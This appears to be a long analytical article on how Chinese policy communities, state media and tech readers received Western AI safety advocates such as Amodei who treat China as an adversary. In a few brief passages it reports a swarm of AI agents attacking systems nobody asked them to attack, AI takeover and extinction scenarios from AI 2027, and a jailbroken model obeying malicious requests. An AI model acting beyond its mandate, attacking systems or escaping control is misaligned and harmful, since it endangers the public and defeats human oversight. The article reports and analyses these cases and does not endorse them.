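# How Chinese policy communities read Western AI safety advocates who treat China as an adversary

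## Who in China reads Western writing on AI risk, and whose words carry authority?

Western safety advocates are people and organisations in the United States and allied countries who publicly argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and call for measures against it. Some of them also treat China as an adversary whose progress in AI the West must hold back. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, took both positions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so readers in China had to reconcile his call for joint restraint with his call for an embargo. He proposed slowing the development of the most capable models in three steps, the third of which is coordination with authoritarian governments. He also urged the US government to refuse China both advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan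 a Cold War script* (2026).

Their replies repeatedly mention export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. US companies accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission. The advocates and the US government do not always agree on chips. When Washington moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, Amodei called the idea "crazy" in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Some Chinese commentators see little difference between the American camps. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) cites experts who say that Americans who want a slowdown and those who oppose one both want to contain China.

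### The readers and their rank

Much of the reading happens in private. When Amodei wrote about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in early 2025, engineers, product managers and investors critiqued the essay in closed groups on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a post by a policy analyst who belongs to a few such groups, reports that many members thought Amodei was not entirely wrong, but selective with the facts and small-minded. A few Chinese readers know the people they are reading. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, once worked with Amodei, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

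In this reference, "the Chinese policy community" means the officials, state media, think-tank analysts, scientists and expert commentators who shape or explain Chinese AI policy and respond publicly to Western writing on AI risk. Their statements commit the Chinese state to very different degrees.

| Voice | Role | What a statement commits |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry and commerce ministry | Spokespeople answer journalists; the commerce ministry handles trade disputes, including distillation | The government's public position, on the question at hand |
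| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) | Write and co-sign AI rules | Binding once a rule is final; drafts can change a great deal |
| Ministry of State Security | Runs intelligence and counter-espionage, and warns the public through its own WeChat account | An official view of threats, addressed mainly to citizens |
| *People's Daily* and Xinhua | Newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee; state news agency | The official line, when the article is the outlet's own |
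| *Global Times* | Combative nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group | The paper's own line; no policy commitment |
| State-linked social media accounts, such as the state broadcaster's Yuyuan Tantian | Quick commentary for a mass audience | Less than a newspaper editorial, and easy to disown |
| University and ministry think tanks | Study foreign rules and advise officials | The analyst's own view, within political limits |
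| Scientists on state advisory bodies | Advise on research and regulation | The scientist's own view |
| Private technology media, personal columns and posts | News, translation and opinion | The writer's view alone |

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that senior scientists and academics often have more influence on policy in China than their peers do in the United States. Company executives, who dominate the American debate, are less eager and less able to shape the Chinese one. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, is perhaps China's most respected computer scientist. As of 2024, Gao Wen, who heads a major AI laboratory, was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. A warning from either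 man doesn't bind the government, but an official drafting a rule may well give it more thought than repeated editorials in the *Global Times*.

### Why one commentary is not "China's view"

Foreign readers easily misjudge how much authority these sources carry, as happened with the first replies to Amodei's September essay. Stan reported in a headline that "Beijing" had called the plan a Cold War script. The phrase came from a *Global Times* editorial, and The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) correctly attributes it to the state-backed tabloid. Stan also wrote that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof of American "technological hegemony". But the ministry made that remark about US accusations of distillation on 9 September, three days before Amodei published, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations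 on Chinese AI firms* (2026) records.

Reprints can also make an article look more authoritative than it is. People's Daily (2026) reprinted on its website a same-day *Global Times* report that attacked Amodei's proposals as "hostile" and "groundless." Readers who miss the credit under the headline could take the tabloid's report for a verdict from the Central Committee's own newspaper.

The foreign ministry's reply, which carries the most authority, was barely two sentences long, and its wording changed in English. According to CCTV4's *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (2026), from a channel of the state broadcaster, a journalist asked on 14 September about American AI companies' claims that China's AI development threatens the United States. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt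 the global governance of AI. Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), has "fear-mongering" in place of "threat narratives", and presents the remark alongside the American executives' call for a slowdown and Amodei's warning about China. Someone who reads only the English could conclude that the ministry had dismissed warnings about AI itself. In the Chinese version, Guo objects to talk of a threat from China and gives no opinion on whether anyone should slow down.

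Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, looked beyond the ministries and state papers to the technology press and policy specialists, and found more scepticism than rejection. They doubted Amodei's motives and whether the plan could work. Some observers abroad, however, took the official replies to mean that China had rejected all cooperation on safety. Chinese elites also disagree about AI in general. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* contrasts advisers who promise a new source of growth with academics, engineers and media commentators who increasingly question the enthusiasm.

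### How an idea reaches a regulation

Public debate in China feeds into policy, but by different routes than in Washington. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the provisions of finished Chinese regulations back to their origins and described a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, something changes in the real world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. Party ideology and President Xi Jinping's priorities then determine whether the change counts as a problem, and of what kind. Scholars, journalists, scientists and company lobbyists argue over solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, competing ministries turn some of those solutions into rules. Ideas move in both directions between the layers, and Sheehan saw little sign in 2023 that Xi was managing AI rules in detail.

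In one of Sheehan's examples, academics and journalists documented how delivery platforms' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous schedules. A 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which began as an attempt to control online news, ended up including protections for workers. In another, Tencent disliked the word "deepfakes" and promoted "deep synthesis" instead, which regulators adopted. In a third, scholars and companies openly debated the internet regulator's strict April 2023 draft rules for generative AI, and the final version was significantly less restrictive. Public anxiety can also reach policymakers. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes how the fear of losing work to AI has spread from ordinary people to the policy community and, as best he can tell, to senior officials, and now appears in policy documents.

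Foreign ideas mostly enter Chinese policy debates through experts. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance drew lessons for China from algorithm rules abroad, and Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but Brussels proved too slow. Sheehan showed in 2024 that worries about catastrophic risk followed a similar path. In 2021 Gao co-authored a paper warning that self-improving AI would by default bring catastrophe. That year an expert committee of the science ministry, led by the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan, asked developers to keep AI always under human control. In October 2023 Xue and Yao joined the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper on extreme risks, and Xi included the phrase about human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative.

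The order of events shows that ideas common in Western writing on AI risk can reach the top of the Chinese system when Chinese scientists with standing take them up. It does not prove that the scientists persuaded Xi. As Sheehan points out, Chinese officials also feared exclusion from international rule-making, which gave them a reason to endorse safety language whether or not they shared the concern. The funnel also suggests that such ideas might get stuck if they come with an attack on the party. Few Chinese policy experts will argue against the prevailing ideology, so such a proposal is awkward for them to defend, whatever its technical merits.

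### What an outside reader cannot see

The party sets limits on this discussion. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) lists articles that censors have removed, including calls for the government to allow foreign AI tools, discussions of whether China was becoming an "AI island", and warnings that AI would lower the quality of creative work. After Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised data surveillance and a planned national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Writers can still discuss job losses and scams, especially when they treat them as questions of responsible governance.

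Business leaders have learned to be careful too. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for years after he criticised financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews, and his silence on AI risk is poor evidence of what he thinks about it.

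In 2023, Sheehan called the Chinese debate on AI regulation "unusually lively and open", referring to specialists arguing over how to regulate. Wang's account sounds different largely because it describes a public that cannot organise to object. Specialists have more freedom to argue, but the party can take it away.

Writers also censor themselves, and occasionally one admits it. On 13 September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal post that went viral and that Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu suggested that AI might lead either to communism or to a world where a few technology companies control most resources. He stopped describing the communist future because he worried that the description would not pass the censors. He showed no such hesitation in writing that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

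Commentators in China can safely criticise an American company, but they are presumably less comfortable agreeing with one in public, particularly in a week when the foreign ministry has rebuked American AI firms. Published Chinese opinion is therefore probably more hostile than private opinion. Zhuang provides some direct evidence for this, describing conversations in which influential members of the policy community voiced growing concern about risks from frontier AI and an interest in slowing down as one possible response. Those conversations are imperfect evidence too, because people choose their words when they talk to researchers from an American think tank.

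### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. In 2018 Xi said that China must ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. If a translator writes "safe", Xi seems to mean that AI systems should not harm people or escape control, whereas "secure" suggests he was talking about national power and China's need to control its own technology. Sheehan concluded from the context that party leaders had used the phrase mainly in the national sense.

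*Anquan* can mean safety as well as security. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The official English text reads "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause is in a section on national security, but the clauses around it deal with disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. Sheehan thought the clause referred to large-scale dangers to the public, though he could not tell which ones the party had in mind.

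*Anquan* sometimes means both safety and security at once. Major Chinese AI companies signed an *anquan* pledge in December 2024, and its English version promised "AI safety and security". Western researchers welcomed the pledge as a sign of common ground. In 2025 China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, responded by pointing to standards that China's internet regulator had published that March. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to them. A Chinese promise of *anquan* may therefore include political censorship, which a Western reader who sees only "safety" will miss. The companies may still care about loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human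 intentions and people cannot stop them.

Chinese critics accuse Washington of 泛安全化 (*fan anquanhua*), roughly "turning everything into a security issue", by which they mean restricting ordinary commerce in the name of national security. The commerce ministry made the same complaint in different words when it said that the US had politicised distillation, "a normal technical and commercial issue". Liu Shaoshan made it against Amodei, arguing that he had combined AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests in a single framework. The charge is easy to make in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an argument that moves from AI safety to national security can look like a trick. Amodei maintains that the two really are connected, on the grounds that the US can slow AI development only as far as its lead over China allows.

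## What do Western safety advocates say about China, and how do they join threat and cooperation?

The idea that the United States must be ahead before it can slow down predates Amodei's September essay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within the decade, and thought it would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. He believed China could still win by stealing the American laboratories' secrets and then building more data centres and power plants than the United States. He asked the US government to secure the laboratories against spies and eventually take charge of developing superintelligence. He argued that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to fix safety problems, which a lead of a month or two would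 barely allow.

Aschenbrenner's plan ended with an offer to Beijing, to be made once China could see that it was going to lose. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous systems.

The US government had already begun to act on a similar fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip restrictions partly to the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in every area) would gain irreversible dominance.

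### From DeepSeek to a ban on Chinese-owned customers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released r1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and set off what the Institute for Law & AI called "something of a panic" in the United States. Some commentators concluded that export controls had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they were "even more existentially important" than before. If China could get millions of advanced chips, he wrote, both countries would have very powerful AI, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. Without them, the United States and its allies might hold a long-lasting lead. He still wanted China to share in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

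Two other texts that spring paid more attention to how China might respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned against an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. They argued that China would see the attempt coming and sabotage it, just as Washington would sabotage a Chinese one, and they hoped this mutual threat would deter both governments. They still wanted Washington to track advanced chips and make more of them at home. They also saw common ground with Beijing in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, much as Washington and Moscow had both tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

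In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies steal a leading American model, and American leaders, afraid of losing the race, press on with a system their own researchers distrust. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the United States pools its computing power, slows down long enough to build AI it can trust, and makes a treaty with China. Around 2030, the AI systems on both sides then help bring down the Communist Party in a bloodless coup. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation, but a reader in Beijing would have good reason to notice that the Party falls after the treaty is made.

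In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities based there. Tarun Chhabra, who leads the company's national security policy, told a Senate hearing that December that no other leading AI company had gone as far. He also called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. The ban offered Beijing nothing, but Anthropic gave up potential customers by imposing it, so its position on China is hard to dismiss as mere talk.

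### What Amodei and Anthropic wrote in 2026

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, contains his fullest account of why he fears a Chinese lead in AI. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that might use AI to seize power, ahead of democratic governments, other states with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He asks Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and data centres, and he wants democracies to use AI in intelligence work that would "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also calls for an international taboo on the worst abuses, such as mass surveillance with powerful AI. He rules out a joint slowdown because he cannot see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. Instead, he argues, export controls would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more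 carefully.

In May, Anthropic put numbers on that buffer in *2028* (2026), which describes two futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, the lead is still growing, and democracies write the rules. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries, and the party has near-frontier AI for surveillance and hacking. To reach the good one, Anthropic asked Washington to stop chip smuggling and close other gaps in the controls, punish distillation, and promote American AI abroad. It supported talks on safety with Chinese experts, but neither future includes a joint slowdown.

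The offer widened a little in June, when Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met its standards, and he hoped the whole world eventually would. Those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei's own account of how the party governs implies that China could not join without changing the way it rules, which is a far bigger concession than accepting a safety rule. The Toda Peace Institute, which works on conflict resolution, called the result a closed group of states in practice.

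Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow AI development, on his personal website on 12 September. Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that this was a change of course, since in January Amodei had thought slowing down impossible. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

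His view of China had changed much less. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Besides the embargo on chips and equipment, he asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, as Stan reported. The *Global Times* quoted him as expecting these measures to widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". The third step of his plan was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible".

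In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) again argued that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause, but only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is a clear case of conditional cooperation, an offer to act jointly that takes effect only if the other side verifiably does its part.

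Between January and December, Amodei went from ruling out a deal with Beijing to naming terms for one, but the restrictions he wanted stayed much the same. He also kept much the same adversarial framing, presenting China or its ruling party as a threat whose progress in AI others must hold back. In September he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State*.

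### The argument for leading first

The texts differ in tone and detail, but the hawkish ones share an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. China lacks advanced chips, so controls on chips, chipmaking tools and distillation can widen the American lead.
2. A longer lead gives American developers time to make their systems safe without being overtaken.
3. The lead also gives Washington leverage over Beijing.
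4. With that leverage, Washington can get an agreement that both sides can verify.
5. The United States should therefore restrict China first and negotiate afterwards.

Aschenbrenner came closest to stating the whole chain. Amodei's later position is looser. He wrote that his three steps need not follow strictly in order, and he wants talks and controls at the same time, but he has never suggested relaxing the controls to get the talks started.

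The claim about chips has the most evidence. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have also named the chip shortage as a main obstacle. Yet Anthropic estimates that American models were only "several months" ahead in May 2026, after more than three years of controls. The company blames smuggling, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and distillation. If it is right, better enforcement could extend the lead, but tighter rules will achieve less if Chinese engineers have mostly found their own ways around the shortage.

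Advocates disagree about how much time safety work needs, and so about whether an American lead would provide enough. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of 12 to 24 months would provide roughly that much time, so by his estimate the United States could do most of the work without China. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the work will take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he points out that the American lead is far shorter than that and concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary, however tight the controls.

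It is also unclear whether the leader would use the time for safety. In January Amodei talked about using up the lead this way, but in the good future Anthropic describes for 2028, American companies keep extending it. In September he promised that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". These statements can be consistent if the controls slow China at least as much as the United States slows itself. But then American restraint leaves China no closer to catching up, so Beijing has less reason to see it as a concession.

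The claim about leverage gets the least support in the texts. Aschenbrenner reasoned that a country certain to lose has no better option than a deal. Anthropic wrote that prospects for talks are best when the United States has a large advantage, but gave no example of a rival that became more cooperative as it fell further behind. It also expected the leverage to be used for more than safety, listing "AI governance, strategic competition, and trade". A Chinese official could fairly conclude that Washington would make further demands after an agreement on AI.

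### Why a reasonable person might believe it

The strongest reason to want a lead over China is the risk that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Every past dictatorship has needed large numbers of people to watch, censor and shoot on its behalf, and sometimes they have refused. AI systems that read every message and direct every drone would remove the need for those people, and Amodei worries that citizens could then never overthrow such a government. He points to China's surveillance of the Uyghurs as an early version, and writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. If he is right, waiting to see how the Chinese Communist Party behaves is a poor plan, because nobody could correct the mistake later.

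Amodei singles out China because it combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. The argument doesn't depend on Chinese leaders being uniquely wicked. He also fears that democracies will turn AI on their own citizens, and he wants firm limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda. If AI does come to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become unbeatable, so it would matter a great deal who reaches that point first.

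A close race could also make AI less safe in both countries, since companies that expect a rival to overtake them within weeks will be tempted to skip tests. Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The center belongs to one of the rival governments, but so wide a gap is hard to explain by bias alone. Weak safeguards are a reason to engage with Chinese developers as well as to restrict them, but Anthropic uses them mainly to argue for restrictions.

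Chip controls also look mild compared with the alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses sabotaging a rival's AI projects and even attacking its data centres. Refusing to sell chips harms nobody directly, and Washington can quickly reverse the decision. Someone who thinks catastrophe is a few years away, and doubts that Beijing would keep a promise outsiders couldn't check, might well choose chip controls first and hope for a treaty later.

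### Advocates who leave the rivalry out or want talks first

Many people who are at least as worried about AI as Amodei never mention a Chinese threat. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. It addressed both appeals to developers everywhere, and Andrew Yao signed the second. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Western and Chinese scientists draft joint statements. Russell has compared the contest between countries to a race towards the edge of a cliff. A panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026 also favoured cooperation over rivalry.

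The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that the United States and China would lead together and that would limit AI training in both countries. The campaign group PauseAI also wants a treaty that China signs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that most supporters of a pause want a mutual one. It also estimates that the safety rules now under discussion would reduce America's advantage over China by only 1 or 2%. If so, the United States could adopt them without first widening its lead.

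*Please don't win the AI race* goes further and treats an American victory as a danger in itself, even if the winning system obeyed its makers perfectly. The essay asks Americans to imagine that China is ahead and that their few remaining informants cannot tell them by how much.

The *AI 2027* writers now reverse the order of the lead-first argument. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks Washington should resume development and look for ways to slow China down only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race. Lifland and Amodei both accept that restrictions may be necessary, but Lifland would start with a US pause, while Amodei would start by restricting China.

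Others want the United States to keep its lead while talking to China. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, followed the letter by recommending that Washington and Beijing draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them while the United States kept building data centres. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to take up the subject in their September dialogue.

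Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both backed the slowdown within hours, an agreement that ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described as unusual. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI still wanted to pace development in December. Supporting a slower pace did not commit either man to Amodei's view of China. Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner for Xi in late September.

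### Who counts as a safety advocate?

It is debatable whether all these people are safety advocates. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI and then started an investment fund that bets on AI's growth. Wang's company won a $249 million deal with the US Defense Department in 2022, according to Transformer, and he has publicly urged America to win an "AI war". Altman's and Musk's companies are competing to build the systems that the two men warn could be catastrophic.

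Amodei is the hardest case to judge. His company spends heavily on safety research and has supported laws that its competitors opposed. But when he called for a slowdown, the company was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to accept that the concern was genuine but still objected to letting the industry police itself.

If a safety advocate is anyone who publicly warns about AI and calls for action, all of them qualify, whatever else they want. A stricter definition that left out everyone who profits from building AI would exclude Amodei and his essay, which drew the Chinese replies of September 2026.

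## How do China's technology press and online readers treat these texts?

Chinese technology readers had known Amodei's warnings for months when Chinese officials rebuked American AI companies in September 2026. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised *The Adolescence of Technology* in urgent terms the day after he published it in January. It called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although his essay ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most dangerous potential user of AI.

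China's technology press and online readers often treated these texts kindly. Calvin Duff, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western texts and reported the results in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). All four texts predict superintelligence within a few years and give the rivalry between the United States and China a central place.

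| Text | Chinese sources | Likely total readers | Sources that mention US-China competition | State-affiliated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately | None found |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported separately | A state-backed think tank |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 60% | The Paper, a state news site |
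| *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | More than 20 | Over 1 million | 18% | The Paper |
| All four | 61 | | 43% | |

Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the text they covered. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The largest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. One user there compared humanity to passengers who are still choosing a restaurant while the front of their car hangs over a cliff. Aschenbrenner's essay received a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after it appeared, when his hedge fund's returns made news.

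Texts that don't treat China as an adversary got similar treatment. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel that included the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Several Chinese sites then carried a commentary that stressed his fear of human extinction and his hopes for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

### What the editors took out

Wallstreetcn, a large Chinese provider of financial news, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay, *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), on 29 January. Duff noticed that it lacked the paragraph naming the Chinese Communist Party as a threat and thought the rest was intact. But the English version on a brokerage's news feed also lacks several other passages, including an item on AI surveillance, a remark about TikTok as party propaganda, and the sentences that oppose selling chips to the party.

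The cuts left inconsistencies in the translation. Amodei lists the actors he fears "in order of severity", with the Chinese Communist Party first. The translation keeps the ranking but drops its first entry, so democracies with advanced AI now come first. A few paragraphs later, Amodei sorts four uses of AI into two that are plainly illegitimate and two that are harder to judge, but the translated list has only three.

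Other hostile material survived. Readers could still learn that China was several years behind in making advanced chips, that Amodei saw no reason to help its AI industry catch up, that he wanted to slow down "authoritarian countries" by denying them hardware, and even that he thought dictatorship might become unacceptable as a form of government. In the missing paragraph, he gives his main reason for worrying about China in particular, denies any "animus" towards the country, and praises its people. Without it, his request for chip controls looks more like ordinary rivalry than it does in the original. The English on the feed is a machine translation, so its exact wording proves little, but poor translation hardly explains why these particular passages are missing.

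Smaller outlets made similar changes. One technology account wrote about the misuse of AI to seize power without saying who Amodei had in mind. A headhunting firm translated the essay and replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

*AI 2027* had received the same treatment a year earlier. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined nine Chinese items from the first days after the scenario's release in April 2025. The most prominent was an article by AI Era with a timeline that left out every event involving China, including the Chinese spies and the national AI project in Beijing. In AI Era's version, programming becomes automatic, AI takes some jobs, and humans begin to lose control, apparently without any international rivalry. The article went from WeChat to Sina Finance and then to The Paper. If this is the item that Duff counted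 as state coverage of *AI 2027*, a state outlet had reprinted a private account's article with the same omissions.

### Caution or lack of interest?

Duff and the LessWrong post both suggest self-censorship as an explanation, and neither reports evidence of an official order. The originals were freely accessible in mainland China. The *AI 2027* website opened without special software, even though a coup topples the party in one of its endings. A few writers discussed the sensitive parts. The blogger Liu Wei described the fictional theft of an American model and China's struggle to catch up, but referred to China by a joking nickname, "East Big" (东大). A user of Juejin, a site for programmers, covered the race, the theft and Taiwan in a post titled "A Science Fiction Article". The post had 24 views after two weeks.

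Editors have reason to be careful even without being told to. A March 2026 Carnegie Endowment commentary described a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi Jinping and immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Many of the articles in Duff's collection also appeared on WeChat, and their writers risked losing accounts with large followings.

Duff also thinks that editors expected their readers to care more about technology than geopolitics. Wallstreetcn's introduction to Amodei's essay supports this. It leads with AI that could outdo Nobel Prize winners within two years, economic growth of 10 to 20% a year and the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, which suit a site that investors read. It also mentions his call for strict chip controls, so the editors did not hide the chip dispute entirely.

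The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of article. A short summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* can easily leave out the party, which is one entry in one of the essay's five categories of risk. *AI 2027* is a story about a race against a Chinese company and is much harder to retell without China. That difference could explain much of the gap between 18% and 60% without censorship. But lack of interest is a poor explanation when a translator works through an essay paragraph by paragraph and skips the one about the party, or replaces the party's name with a vaguer phrase.

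It is sometimes impossible to tell why material about China was left out. One uploader put Chinese subtitles on only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*. The missing part includes a section titled "Race with China", but also one on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. The uploader may have been avoiding politics or may have found three hours too much to subtitle.

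### How far the numbers go

"Neutral" in Duff's count means that an article did not take a side, not that the writer or anyone else was persuaded. Chinese technology accounts compete for clicks, as Western ones do, so they have reason to report a famous chief executive's prediction of doom whether or not their editors believe it. One person judged all the sources, and another researcher might have drawn the line between neutral and sympathetic coverage differently.

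The sources also borrow from one another. Several early reports on *AI 2027* gave its length as 76 pages instead of 71, a mistake they probably copied. A single editor's decision to leave China out could spread in the same way, so the 61 sources may reflect rather fewer independent decisions.

Nearly all of Duff's material comes from technology and finance media and their readers, so it reveals little about ministries or party newspapers. Duff inferred that China had no coherent state-led account of transformative AI, which may have been right in May 2026. But Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes a quarrel over distillation that was already growing by then, with a White House memorandum and bills in both houses of Congress. Four months later, state media attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown.

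Comments from readers who went to the English originals were less polite than the articles. The LessWrong post describes a Zhihu thread on *AI 2027* with more than 36 replies and 155,480 views. Many participants objected to China's role as the antagonist. One claimed that 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants and asked why its former employees hated China. Others suspected that the forecast was meant to steer American policy, and some responded by calling for Beijing to be tougher on the United States.

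The thread wasn't uniformly hostile. One user took the scenario more seriously because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before. Another questioned its assumptions about how hard it would be to keep AI under control, which safety researchers in California also debate. People who write long answers about AI forecasts aren't typical readers, but the thread suggests that readers who saw the adversarial passages discussed them as a topic in their own right.

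### The engineers answer Amodei on DeepSeek

Amodei argued openly for restricting China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. One member of a private WeChat group replied, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter," according to Geopolitechs. An engineer observed that Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang and Amodei were all now asking for restrictions on Chinese AI, and concluded that the field had become about picking sides.

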